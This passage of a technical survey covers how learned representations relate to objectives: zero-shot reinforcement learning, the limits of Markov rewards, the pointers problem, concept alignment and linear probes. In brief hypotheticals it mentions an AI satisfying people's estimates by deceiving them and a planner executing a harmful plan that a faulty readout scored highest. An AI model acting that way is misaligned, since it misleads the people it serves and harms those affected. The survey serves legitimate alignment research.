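A joint belief about ten yes-or-no facts takes 1,023 numbers to specify, whereas ten separate beliefs take only ten. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that small transformers trained on several independent hidden processes represent each process separately, in its own set of directions nearly perpendicular to the others. If recovery and honesty are independent, such a representation loses nothing, because the chance of both is the product of the two chances. But a linear readout cannot multiply, so it again cannot compute the probability of "recovered and told". The separation is less clean in pretrained language models, where *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) describes directions that overlap and share information. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that beliefs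 about continuous quantities lie on curved surfaces, where a linear readout fitted in one region is not valid everywhere.

All these experiments looked for beliefs that the researchers already knew how to calculate. Nobody can calculate the correct belief state for natural language, so the alternative is to search a model's activations for the shapes characteristic of belief states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a group of features can form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent just by dividing up the range of a single variable, without representing a mixture of probabilities. Only one cluster of features still supported an interpretation as beliefs after tests of both prediction and intervention.

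## Agents trained before their reward is known

Unlike a network that only predicts, an agent changes the world by acting. A representation learned before the agent's objective is chosen must therefore preserve the consequences of each action as well as the current state.

The usual model of such an agent is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability *p(s′ | s, a)* of moving to state *s′* after action *a* in state *s*, and a reward *r(s, a)*, the expected score for that step. "Markov" means the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value is the expected total discounted reward, in which a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by *γ*ᵗ for a discount *γ* between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to find a high-value policy, so the reward function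 defines the objective.

### When two states can share a representation

A structure-preserving map between two such processes sends each state of the larger one to a group, and the groups are the states of the smaller one. Two states can go into the same group if they agree on two things for every action:

- the expected reward
- the probability of moving into each group.

*Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) illustrates this with a nine-cell grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 by entering the right-hand column. Treating the three cells of each column as one state gives a three-state version of the grid. Moving up or down then leaves the agent in the same state, and the actions "right, down, right" from the left-hand column earn rewards of 0, 0 and 1 in both the full grid and the three-state version.

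The second condition is easy to violate. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an example in which actions *a* and *b* lead from a first state to two different states, which an abstraction then merges. Taking *a* from the merged state earns 0 if the agent's previous action was *a* and 1 if it was *b*. The merged process is no longer Markov, because the reward depends on the previous action, which the merged state does not record.

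Both conditions refer to a particular reward. If the reward could be any of a family, merged states must agree on every reward in that family, as the patient's outcomes had to, and must also lead to the same states.

### A lock with a broken dial

For a single task, an agent could keep much less information. Let *Q(s, a)* be the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. A value-based abstraction merges two states whenever each action has the same *Q* in both. A reward-based abstraction merges two states only if every sequence of actions earns the same expected rewards from both, a slightly weaker requirement than the two conditions above.

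Lehnert and Littman compared the two on a simulated combination lock with three dials of five digits each, giving 125 states. Each action turned one dial by one digit. In the training lock, the right dial was broken and spun at random, and the agent earned a reward of 1 when the left and middle dials both showed 4. The first test lock had a new combination, 2 on the left and 3 in the middle, and its left dial turned the other way. The agents then learned this lock by trial and error, using an abstraction computed from the training lock.

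An agent using the reward-based abstraction learned the first test lock almost as fast as one whose designers had told it to ignore the right dial. An agent using the value-based abstraction learned more slowly than one with no abstraction, and did not find the best policy, because the value-based abstraction merges 3–2 and 2–3, and only 2–3 opens the test lock. It merges them because in the training lock both are three turns from opening, and turning either dial brings the agent one turn closer, so each action has the same value in both.

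The reward-based abstraction failed too when the researchers changed which dial was broken. In a second test lock, the middle dial spun at random, the right dial mattered, and the agent did worse than one with no abstraction. The abstraction had dropped the right dial because no reward in training had depended on it. It had kept only the differences between states that affected the training reward, while the value-based abstraction had kept an ordering of states by how good they were for one task.

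### Storing where each policy leads

An agent can avoid relying on a training reward by learning where its policies lead. For a given policy, the successor measure is

*M(s, a, x)* = Σₜ *γ*ᵗ × (probability that the agent enters state *x* at step *t* + 1), with *t* = 0, 1, 2 and so on,

when it starts in *s*, takes action *a* and follows the policy from then on. This is a discounted count of visits. If the reward depends only on the state entered, the policy's value is

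*Q(s, a)* = Σₓ *M(s, a, x) r(x)*.

The reward appears in this sum only as a set of weights, so anyone who has *M* for a policy can compute the policy's value under any reward, just as the list of four probabilities gave the expected score of any objective for the patient.

The full table is far too large for most worlds, so agents learn a compressed version. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this. One uses a short list of features *φ(x)* for each state *x* and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, *r(x)* = *φ(x)* · *w*. The value is then *ψ(s, a)* · *w*, where the successor features *ψ(s, a)* = Σₓ *M(s, a, x) φ(x)* are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent will meet. Di Ventura and colleagues note that suitable features always exist for a single reward, because the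 reward itself can be the only feature. Finding a short list that works for many rewards is difficult.

Forward–backward representations learn the features and the visits together. They approximate the successor measure as a product of two short vectors:

*M(s, a, x)* ≈ *F(s, a, z)* · *B(x) ρ(x)*.

Here *ρ(x)* is the share of state *x* in the training data, and *z* is a task vector that determines which policy the agent follows. The approximation has low rank, which means that two thin tables replace one enormous one. Substituting it into the formula for *Q* gives

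*Q(s, a)* ≈ *F(s, a, z)* · *z*, provided that *z* = Σₓ *ρ(x) B(x) r(x)*.

The task vector *z* is the average of *B(x) r(x)* over the data, and in each state the agent takes the action with the highest *F(s, a, z)* · *z*. The agent trains on many task vectors without access to the rewards it will later be given. Once a reward is specified, the user scores a sample of states and computes *z*, and the agent can act immediately. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning. With successor features, the task vector is instead the set of weights from a linear regression of the reward on *φ*.

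### A reward that projects to zero

Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) state in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* that both methods guarantee an optimal policy for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features. This guarantee assumes that training has succeeded exactly, and it does not cover other rewards.

Take three states with the features (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all equally common in the data. Regression gives the following task vectors:

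| Reward in states 1, 2, 3 | Task vector | Reward that the agent pursues |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, −1, 0 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, −1, 0.1 | (0, 0.1) | 0, 0, 0.1 |

The first reward is in the span, so it is preserved. In the second, the rewards for the good and bad states cancel out, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. The third is arguably worse, because the agent goes to state 3 for a reward of 0.1 when state 1 would have given ten times as much. Scoring more samples would not help. If state 1 were twice as common in the data as each of the others, the second reward would become 1/3, 1/3, 0, and the agent would value the bad state as much as the good one.

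Giving every state distinct features is not enough either. Suppose the three states have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Any reward that is linear in these features must give state 3 the sum of the other two rewards. The reward 1, 1, 0 does not, and its closest fit is 1/3, 1/3, 2/3. The agent therefore prefers state 3, which has the lowest true reward.

A perfect factorisation gives a stronger guarantee. Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) observe in *TD-JEPA* that if the product reproduces the successor measure of every policy the agent has learned, and those policies are optimal for the rewards in the span, the agent acts optimally for any reward. This is consistent with the example. If states 1 and 2 have identical features and the factorisation is exact, every learned policy must enter the two states equally often. No policy can then gain from the difference between them,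 so zero is the right answer. The problem arises when the agent could have visited one and avoided the other, because the factorisation is then wrong.

In practice the factorisation is always somewhat wrong. For a policy that never leaves its current state, the table of visits has entries only on its diagonal, and an exact factorisation needs as many features as there are states. Bagatella and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of their method, that the error in the values is at most twice the error of the factorisation for all rewards of a given size. But an agent with few features has to ignore some differences between states, and minimising the total error favours keeping those that affect visits most, whether or not anyone cares about them.

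### How well these agents serve new rewards

Bagatella and colleagues developed TD-JEPA at Meta. The method learns features by predicting its own representations of the states that each policy will reach. They tested it on 65 tasks in 13 simulated settings. In four settings, the tasks rewarded the agent for controlling a simple body, such as a walker or a four-legged robot. In the other nine, every task was to reach a goal, such as a place in a maze or an arrangement of cubes. For comparison, they ran seven other methods with the same network design and comparable tuning.

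| Tests | Agent's input | TD-JEPA | Best of the seven others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards (maximum 1,000) | Images | 629 | 582 |
| Rewards (maximum 1,000) | Body measurements | 661 | 648 |
| Goals (success rate) | Images | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| Goals (success rate) | Body measurements | 38.0% | 39.0% |

An agent that never trained on these rewards can get about two-thirds of the maximum score. For goals, however, success rates vary widely around the average. Working from images, TD-JEPA succeeded 97 per cent of the time in one maze, 0.2 per cent in another, and 3 per cent in a task with two cubes.

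An agent can score low even when its features contain the information a task needs. Bagatella and colleagues took the image-based control tasks with the largest shortfall, froze the part of the network that encodes states, and trained the rest on the now-known reward. The agents then often performed well. In those cases the representation had kept the relevant differences, so the shortfall must have come from the task vector or the policies.

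Bendib and colleagues identify the choice of training tasks as one cause. Most methods draw tasks at random from all directions in the space of task vectors, but the behaviours a body can produce occupy a small part of that space. With many features, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to all of these behaviours, so every policy gets almost the same reward and the agent has little to learn from. Bendib and colleagues instead add up the discounted features along each of several stretches of recorded behaviour and train the agent on task vectors that point in the same directions as these sums.

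The experiments used seven ways of learning features and twelve tasks, four for each of three bodies: a cheetah that walks or runs forwards or backwards, a walker that stands, walks, runs or flips, and a four-legged robot that stands, walks, runs or jumps. For each task, the agent saw the rewards of 5,120 random states. The new method raised scores by 20 per cent on average, and the difference was larger with more features. At 750 and 1,000 features, agents that practised on random tasks nearly failed with the cheetah and the walker, while agents using the new method still performed well.

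Adding features widens the span of rewards that can be expressed, but the agent may get worse at pursuing rewards within it. The remedy also narrows what the agent practises, since behaviour that is possible but rare in the data yields few training tasks. All twelve test rewards are for ordinary movements of the kind that the data probably contain. Nobody in these studies chose a reward because it depended on a difference that the features might have dropped, so the scores are weak evidence of how an agent would handle such a reward.

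Jeen (2024) found in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that forward–backward agents trained on small or uniform datasets overestimate the value of actions missing from the data. When Jeen added noise to the observations used to compute the task vector, the agents misidentified the task. An agent can therefore pursue the wrong objective even if someone has specified the right one and the features can express it.

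Other work does not require the agent to succeed immediately. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud search the space of task vectors by trying out the resulting behaviours. The search works well early in training, long before the agent is good at turning a reward directly into a policy. Having a wide range of behaviours is evidently easier than picking the right one from a description of the reward. Vereecken and colleagues transfer skills (reusable sequences of actions) by describing states through predictions of events that many tasks share. These skills considerably speed up learning in new tasks, but the agent still has to learn each task. The manuscript appeared in 2026, but the research dates from 2018 to 2021.

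### When the agent keeps every state

Even if the representation keeps every state separate and any reward function is allowed, some objectives cannot be expressed, because each reward applies to a single step and people often care about how steps combine.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove this with a counterexample that has two states and two actions. The acceptable policies are the two that take each action in exactly one of the states. Imagine a guard who makes two rounds and checks either the north door or the south door on each. The policies "north, south" and "south, north" are good, because they check both doors, and "north, north" and "south, south" are bad. The state is simply the number of the round. Write *N*₁ for the reward for checking the north door on the first round, *S*₂ for checking the south door on the second (already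 discounted), and so on. The values of the two good policies then add up to

(*N*₁ + *S*₂) + (*S*₁ + *N*₂),

and the values of the two bad ones add up to (*N*₁ + *N*₂) + (*S*₁ + *S*₂), which is the same number. So no reward can place both good policies above both bad ones. It is the equation that kept linear readouts from expressing "recovered and told", with time steps in place of facts about the patient.

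If the state also records which door the guard checked first, a reward of 1 for checking the other door on the second round gives exactly the right ranking. The same change works for another of Abel and colleagues' examples, an agent that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, which is one reason Abel and colleagues don't consider rewards that depend on history. It is enough for the state to include the part of the history that matters, such as the first door. But the agent's designers have to know the objective to identify that part, which is a problem if the objective comes later.

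Expected visit counts don't show which visits occur together in the same run, just as the separate chances of recovery and honesty didn't show how often the two occurred together in the patient example. A guard who tosses a coin to choose between the two good policies has the same expected visit counts as one who tosses a coin to choose between the two bad ones.

Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets could not be expressed by any reward. The share of such sets was larger when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The researchers also give an efficient method that, for any finite world, either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

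### Several goals, caution and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine three kinds of objective that people might well want. They say a reward expresses an objective only if it ranks all policies correctly, including mediocre ones. They argue that this is the right test because agents in complex worlds rarely find the best policy. The weaker requirement that a reward make one chosen policy optimal can always be met if that policy makes a fixed choice in each state.

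They show that a single reward can express a combination of several rewards only if the combination amounts to a weighted sum. Suppose that at a fork one road scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, and the other scores the reverse. Someone who judges a policy by its worse expected score would rather toss a coin, which gives an expected 5 on each goal, than choose either road. A weighted sum gives the coin toss the average of the two roads' totals, so it can't rank the coin toss above both roads. Apart from trivial cases, a single reward also can't express a rule that puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties, or one that maximises speed subject to a minimum of safety.

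Caution about risk is also hard to express with a Markov reward. Many people would prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 or nothing with equal chances, even though the second has a higher expected reward. Economists model this preference with a utility that rises less and less steeply as the total grows. Skalse and Abate prove that if two reward functions rank all conceivable courses of events the same way, and the discount is at least 0.5, then one total equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. This uniqueness theorem puts total reward on an interval scale, which does not permit the change of shape that the cautious utility would need. Intuitively, the tenth unit should count for less than the first, but a Markov reward cannot depend on how much the agent has already earned.

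Here too, a richer state can help, such as one that includes the total reward so far, but only if the representation has kept the information about risk. Lehnert and Littman describe one state that leads to a steady reward of 0.5 per step and another that leads, with equal probability, to a reward of 1 per step or to none. Every sequence of actions has the same expected rewards from both states, so an abstraction that keeps only expected rewards may merge them. An agent with a risk-averse objective can then no longer distinguish them.

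Skalse and Abate call the third kind modal, because it concerns what the agent could do. An example is "always be able to return to the start". The agent need not ever return, so its actual trajectory doesn't determine whether it has complied. In any one known world, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and penalise the others. But no single reward works in every world, unless the modal objective did not really depend on what is possible. If a bridge is two-way in one world but one-way in another, stepping onto it should earn a different reward in each.

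A structure-preserving map keeps this kind of information, at least at the level of groups. Merged states have the same chances of reaching each group, so if the agent can return to the starting group from one of them, it can return from all of them. The representation can therefore preserve the relation even though a reward fixed in advance cannot express it. Skalse and Abate point out that algorithms outside the standard form can pursue some objectives of all three kinds. But most methods for learning a reward from human comparisons fit a single Markov reward, which presupposes that people's preferences have this form.

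## Human objectives stated in concepts a machine may lack

The objectives in the previous examples concerned states that a designer had already described, such as the cells of a grid or the dials of a lock. People's own objectives rarely concern such states. Someone may want a friendship to last or a patient's depression to lift, but nobody observes friendship or depression directly. Both are latent variables, quantities that people infer from their observations and use to explain them.

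In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that most human values depend on latent variables, and on what is actually true rather than on anyone's estimate of it. Suppose an AI shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in a remote country, but hardly any of the pictures show it. People rank that world below an otherwise identical one without the genocide only if they see mass graves in a news report. The AI may then wrongly learn that people mind mass killings only when the news covers them.

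Ranking the AI's possible actions instead of pictures would not help much. People would have to predict the results of each action, and their model of the world doesn't include some actions, just as a premodern person's didn't include genetic engineering. Watching what people choose isn't enough either. Someone may care whether a stranger is happy even though none of their choices will ever affect that stranger, so their choices can't reveal that they care.

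The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to a latent variable in a person's model. An AI that adopts the person's model will predict only as well as the person does. If it uses a better model of its own, that model may not contain the variables that the person's objective depends on.

### What recovering a human variable requires

Write *v(x)* for the human variable in outcome *x*, for example 1 if the patient is depressed and 0 if not, and *h(x)* for the machine's activations, as before. The machine's representation is faithful to the variable if some allowed readout *r* satisfies

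*r(h(x))* = *v(x)* for every outcome *x* that the machine can bring about.

Any objective that depends only on *v* can then use *r(h(x))* instead. The condition is demanding because it must hold in every case. Suppose a readout judges 9,999 of 10,000 plans correctly but gives the highest score to the remaining one, which is harmful. A machine that carries out the best-scoring plan will carry out the harmful one. A test on familiar cases would probably miss the error, since a powerful machine's options include outcomes nobody has seen before.

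Matching people's own estimates of *v(x)* is a different condition, which a machine could meet by deceiving them. People can still have good reason to trust someone else's estimate over their own. For example, a patient may think that a psychiatrist is the better judge of depression because of the psychiatrist's training and record. The patient needs good reason to believe that the diagnosis reflects the illness, but doesn't need to share the psychiatrist's concepts. An AI could earn trust in the same way, although people would still have to decide what counts as judging depression well.

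### Merged, split and missing concepts

The condition fails most simply when the machine merges outcomes that people distinguish. A smile can express happiness or be a rigid grin. If a network trained on photographs gives both the same activations, an objective that uses those activations to represent happiness will count rigid grins as happiness too.

A machine can also split what people treat as one thing. Many psychologists think that depression is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single hidden cause. Suppose a machine represents low mood, poor sleep and loss of interest separately, and has no variable for depression. A readout for depression may well exist, since no information has been lost, but it is hard to find. The symptoms come and go together in most of the patients the machine learns from, so a readout that uses only sleep fits the data almost as well as one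 that uses all three. The machine could then prescribe sleeping pills that improve a patient's sleep but leave them just as miserable, and the sleep-only readout would wrongly indicate that the depression was cured.

Splitting also causes a problem when the machine learns people's objectives by watching them. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery's coffee to a fast-food chain's. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice treats all buildings as obstacles, so she goes to the chain. An observer who distinguishes locked from unlocked buildings, and assumes that Alice does too, wrongly concludes that she prefers the chain's coffee.

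Rane and colleagues tested this in three simulated mazes with shortcuts that some walkers did not notice. One such walker reached its preferred goal in only one maze, because the other two required a shortcut. A standard method for inferring rewards from behaviour inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while a method that inferred the walker's concepts and preferences together got it right. A hundred people who watched the same routes also took into account what the walker had noticed. They bound the loss from ignoring the difference in concepts by a quantity proportional to *γ*/(1 − *γ*)², where *γ* is the discount factor. This quantity is 90 when *γ* is 0.9 and 9,900 when *γ* is 0.99, so the possible loss is much greater for an agent that plans far ahead.

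Some human concepts refer to nothing. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, *v(x)* has no value in any outcome, and there is nothing for a readout to recover. This may not matter much if the person only lights incense for the ghosts now and then, since most human values don't depend on ghosts. But suppose a community's members cite their ancestors' happiness as their reason for being honest and not harming relatives. Deleting the variable would delete the stated basis of much of their morality. An AI could instead predict what they would value after learning the truth, but they might not trust their own first reaction and might want time to think. Their behaviour doesn't show what they would value either, because people light incense for different reasons, such as to please ghosts, to fit in, or to enjoy the smell.

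### Carrying an objective over to a new model

The same problem arises when a single agent replaces its model of the world. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, where an ontology is the set of things a model contains. An agent whose model uses classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings would avoid the crisis, but de Blanc rejects this because the designers care about the room, not the readings.

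De Blanc's solution is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one. Let *φ(x | y)* be the probability that new state *y* corresponds to old state *x*. The old utility function *U* then gives each new state the utility

*U*′*(y)* = Σₓ *φ(x | y) U(x)*.

To choose *φ*, de Blanc adds a second translation, from old states to new ones. One can predict the result of an action in the new model directly, or by translating into the old model, predicting there and translating back. De Blanc looks for the pair of translations that makes these two predictions agree as closely as possible, whether one starts from the new model or the old, and for the agent's observations as well as its states. An exact match would mean that the models have the same structure, so the best pair is the closest approximation to a structure-preserving map.

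In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers the corridor has five cells. The second and third columns below come from the best translation found in ten runs of a simple search. The last column shows the same translation applied to a different goal, standing in the second cell.

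| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility, goal "right end" | Utility, goal "second cell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right-hand end keeps its value, as it should. The 0.5 is harder to defend, because whether the new third cell should count depends on why the agent wanted to be in the second cell, and neither model contains that reason. The search for *φ* also does not use the utility function, so it may blur a distinction that the objective depends on. And because the method averages utilities, it would not work for an objective that only ranks outcomes.

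De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models that have finitely many states and share sensors and actions, and it is too slow for large models.

### Could a machine find the translation from easy cases?

People might label the outcomes they understand and leave an algorithm to find a readout for the rest. Some AI safety researchers suspect that no such algorithm can be both safe and useful. Suppose the algorithm takes a predictive network and people's answers to a yes-or-no question in easy cases, then returns a readout. The readout is guaranteed never to answer yes when the truth is no, and to answer yes correctly in at least one case outside the easy set. We can then add its new answers to the labelled data and run the algorithm again. If we can always find a network that computes the information needed for the next step, we can repeat this until every case is covered, so an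 algorithm that generalises slightly would seem to generalise without limit.

How a concept extends to strange cases can depend on what people want it for. Suppose an operation turned every molecule in a pet dog's body into its mirror image. The dog would seem healthy, but it would starve because it could not digest any food on Earth. The same operation on a diamond in a vault would make no difference to anyone, and the diamond would still be in the vault. To treat the two cases differently, the algorithm needs to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds. The labelled data contained only answers to factual questions about ordinary cases, so it is hard to see where the algorithm could have got that knowledge.

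This argument is not a proof, and there are good replies to it. It assumes that the question has a true answer in every case, which presupposes that somebody has settled how to extend the concept. If some cases have no answer, the readout could output "unclear", and a planner could be restricted to outcomes that are clearly good. It also becomes less plausible that a suitable network always exists as the cases get stranger, so the process might stop at some sensible boundary. Many cases have a clear answer but are too complicated for people to check, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault after an elaborate burglary, and an algorithm that handled only those cases would be valuable.

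The replies work well for the diamond. They work less well for the dog, because someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would call the dog healthy and not see the case as unclear. To recognise such cases, an algorithm would need either information about values or a very cautious rule that treated every unfamiliar change as unclear.

### Learning values from human-like similarities

Experiments can partly answer how much shared concepts help a machine learn values. The main experiment is in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024). The learners received a fixed table of how similar any two actions were, and predicted the score of an untried action from the scores of similar ones. If stealing sweets earned a penalty, a learner whose table rated it as similar to stealing a wallet would avoid both.

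The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People in the United States rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness, and judged how similar the actions were. The learners' similarity tables came from sixteen models that turn text into vectors, and from several GPT models that gave similarity ratings directly. The researchers measured each learner's match with people by the rank correlation between its similarities and the human ones.

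Each learner practised for 1,000 steps on half of the actions. At each step it chose one of ten randomly selected actions and received the human score for that action, with a little noise. It then chose among the 25 actions it had not seen, without further feedback. Choices scoring below 50 counted as bad. The table below gives the rank correlations between the match with people and two results, for learners that used kernel regression, a standard way of predicting from similarities.

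| Quality | Average score on new actions | Bad choices during practice |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Social status | 0.55 | −0.19 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.12 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.18 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.17 |

Learners with more human-like similarities did better on new actions for every quality except difficulty, which Wynn and colleagues suspect varies too much between individuals. One set of human similarities helped with nine objectives, which suggests that it preserves differences between actions, not just one ordering of them. The nine objectives are probably not independent, though, since people who call an action immoral are likely to think it lacks integrity too.

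The paper also concludes that human-like representations make learning safer, but the evidence for this is mixed. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, learners with more human-like similarities made slightly more bad choices during practice.

A control experiment shows that which similarities work better depends on the objective. The researchers built a table in which actions were similar if their descriptions had similar lengths. Learners with this table scored 44 on average for morality and made 594 bad choices in 1,000, while learners with the human similarities scored 80 and made 38. When the objective was description length, learners with the length table scored 80 and those with the human similarities scored 70.

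A correlation over all pairs is a much weaker condition than the one for recovering a human variable. Fifty actions form 1,225 pairs, so a learner could merge two actions that people sharply distinguish and still match people closely overall.

The test was too easy for the chat models of 2024. Nine of them chose actions directly from a written list, and most averaged less than one bad choice. The correlation between how closely the models matched people and their average score was only 0.1. Wynn and colleagues attribute this weak correlation to a ceiling effect, since developers had already trained these models extensively on human preferences.

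In the nearest later test, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in much stronger models. They trained four open language models on one value at a time, drawn from 66 in Anthropic's published constitution for its models, and measured how this changed the models' choices in scenarios where other values conflicted. For each value, they also compared the untrained model's activations on replies that supported the value with those on replies that opposed it. The more alike two values were in the activations, the more training on one carried over to the other, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for the best methods. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted this carryover (0.05). A symmetrical measure could have reached at most about 0.89, because training on one value can affect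 another more than the reverse.

This supports the mechanism Wynn and colleagues relied on, in which what a system learns about one case spreads to cases it represents as similar. But Liu and colleagues did not compare the models' similarities with human ones, so the claim that human-like similarities are better for learning values still depends on the small 2024 experiment.

### Do different systems arrive at the same concepts?

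Translation would be much easier if capable systems tended to develop the same concepts. Wentworth gives the example of trees, where examining one gives information about others, so an alien or an AI with a very different model of the world could still recognise the pattern. A stronger claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. Liu and colleagues found some agreement of this kind. The similarities among the 66 values had an average rank correlation of 0.84 between different models and training methods.

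In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) asks when convergence of representations can be proved. A transducer is a machine with hidden states that receives actions and produces outputs with certain probabilities. Two transducers can make identical predictions with different hidden states. An approximate structure-preserving map sends each state of one transducer to a state of the other that behaves almost the same over the next step.

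Without restrictions on the transducers, convergence can fail completely. Cifuentes constructs a simple process that has no exact model onto which all its other exact models map, even if the maps are allowed almost any error. The result is better for linear models, in which the hidden state is a vector and each step multiplies it by a matrix. Suppose a finite number of dimensions can describe a process, and the predictions of any second process differ from those of the first by at most *ε*. If *ε* is small enough, the smallest linear model of the second process maps onto the smallest linear model of the first, with an error proportional to *ε*.

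Predictive transducers are closer to the belief states that Shai and colleagues found in small transformers. A predictive transducer's hidden state holds no information about the future beyond what the visible history provides. For these transducers, Cifuentes proves that two processes can have arbitrarily similar overall predictions while every map between their smallest models has an error of at least one half. This happens when the processes behave very differently after some extremely improbable history. The models do converge if the predictions have to be close after every possible history, however rare, and the process's distinct states differ by a large enough margin.

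Without that condition, two systems with nearly equal average accuracy may represent rare situations in incompatible ways, even when those situations matter greatly to people. The theorems also compare models that have the same actions and observations, which people and language models do not. Cifuentes acknowledges that no experiment has yet found these linear transducers inside a trained network.

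Sceptics accept that current networks converge but attribute this to their training data. Vision models learn from photographs people chose to take, with cameras built for the wavelengths human eyes can see. Language models learn from what people chose to write. Both kinds of data describe the same world of medium-sized objects and social relations, so networks trained on them would develop similar concepts even if other sets of concepts described reality equally well. A network trained only on quantum simulations or on the large-scale structure of the universe might develop quite different concepts.

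Defenders of convergence can answer that a network trained on all these kinds of data together would still arrive at a single set of concepts. Sceptics doubt this, partly because physics uses different concepts at different scales and the theories do not always fit together neatly. Even describing the motions of molecules in terms of temperature and pressure involves choosing which details to ignore. Defenders have a good reply in this case, since only a few quantities, such as a gas's energy and volume, soon still reflect its earlier state, and any observer who wants to predict the gas will need them.

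It is much less clear that friendship or personal autonomy resembles the energy of a gas. A language model trained on human writing will represent friendship whether convergence comes from the structure of the world or from human data, because people write about friendship constantly. The source of convergence matters more for a system that learns mainly from laboratory instruments or from its own trial and error. Such a system may still develop the concepts that people's objectives depend on if convergence comes from the structure of the world, but there is little reason to expect that if it comes from human data.

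## Probes on trained vision models and on untrained networks

Researchers usually test whether a network has a concept by fitting a linear probe, and they take a high score as evidence that the network represents the concept. The practice rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which in its best-known wording is the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that 612 papers had used the phrase by the end of 2025. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis to justify their linear tools and do not test it.

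Linear probes often score well on untrained networks, even though these networks have random weights and have learned nothing. This complicates the use of probes to study learned representations.

### Why random weights can be enough

Suppose the input is a single number *t*, and a network computes a thousand waves of the form cos(*wt* + *b*), with *w* and *b* drawn at random for each wave. A weighted sum of enough such waves can approximate almost any smooth curve. Fitting a linear probe means choosing those weights, so the network only has to provide a large variety of shapes.

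Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, work out how many random features are enough. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, some linear readout has a mean squared error of at most *ε* once the number of features reaches

*kK*²*R*² / (*εδ*).

Here *k* is the number of quantities to recover, *K* is the largest size a feature can have, and *R* measures how complicated the quantities are compared with the shapes the network produces. In the proof, each quantity is an average, over all possible random features, of the feature times a weight. A network with *d* features is a random sample of *d* terms from that average, and the squared error of a sample average shrinks in proportion to 1/*d*.

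How wide a random network must be for a probe to recover *R* depends on how complicated *R* is as a function of the pixels. The brightness of a picture is a simple function, so a random network of modest width is enough. Whether a patient in the picture has consented to treatment is so complicated a function that the required width would presumably be impractically large. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence of learning when *R* is simple, and better evidence when *R* is complicated.

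### Three further tests

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this situation with what they call a linear world model. Let *z(x)* be the list of quantities for input *x*, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The activations *h(x)* are a linear world model of *z* if

*h(x)* = *W z(x)* + *μ* + *e(x)*,

where *W* and *μ* are constants, the remainder *e* is uncorrelated with *z*, and the variance of *e* is small compared with that of *W z*. The activations are then little more than a stretched and rotated copy of the quantities, and equal steps in a quantity produce nearly equal steps in the activations. This is a much stronger condition than being able to recover *z* with a probe. A probe can succeed even if nearly all the variation in the activations has nothing to do with *z*.

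Reverse prediction runs the regression the other way, from the quantities to the activations:

*R*²(reverse) = 1 − (mean squared error in predicting *h* from *z*) / (total variance of *h*).

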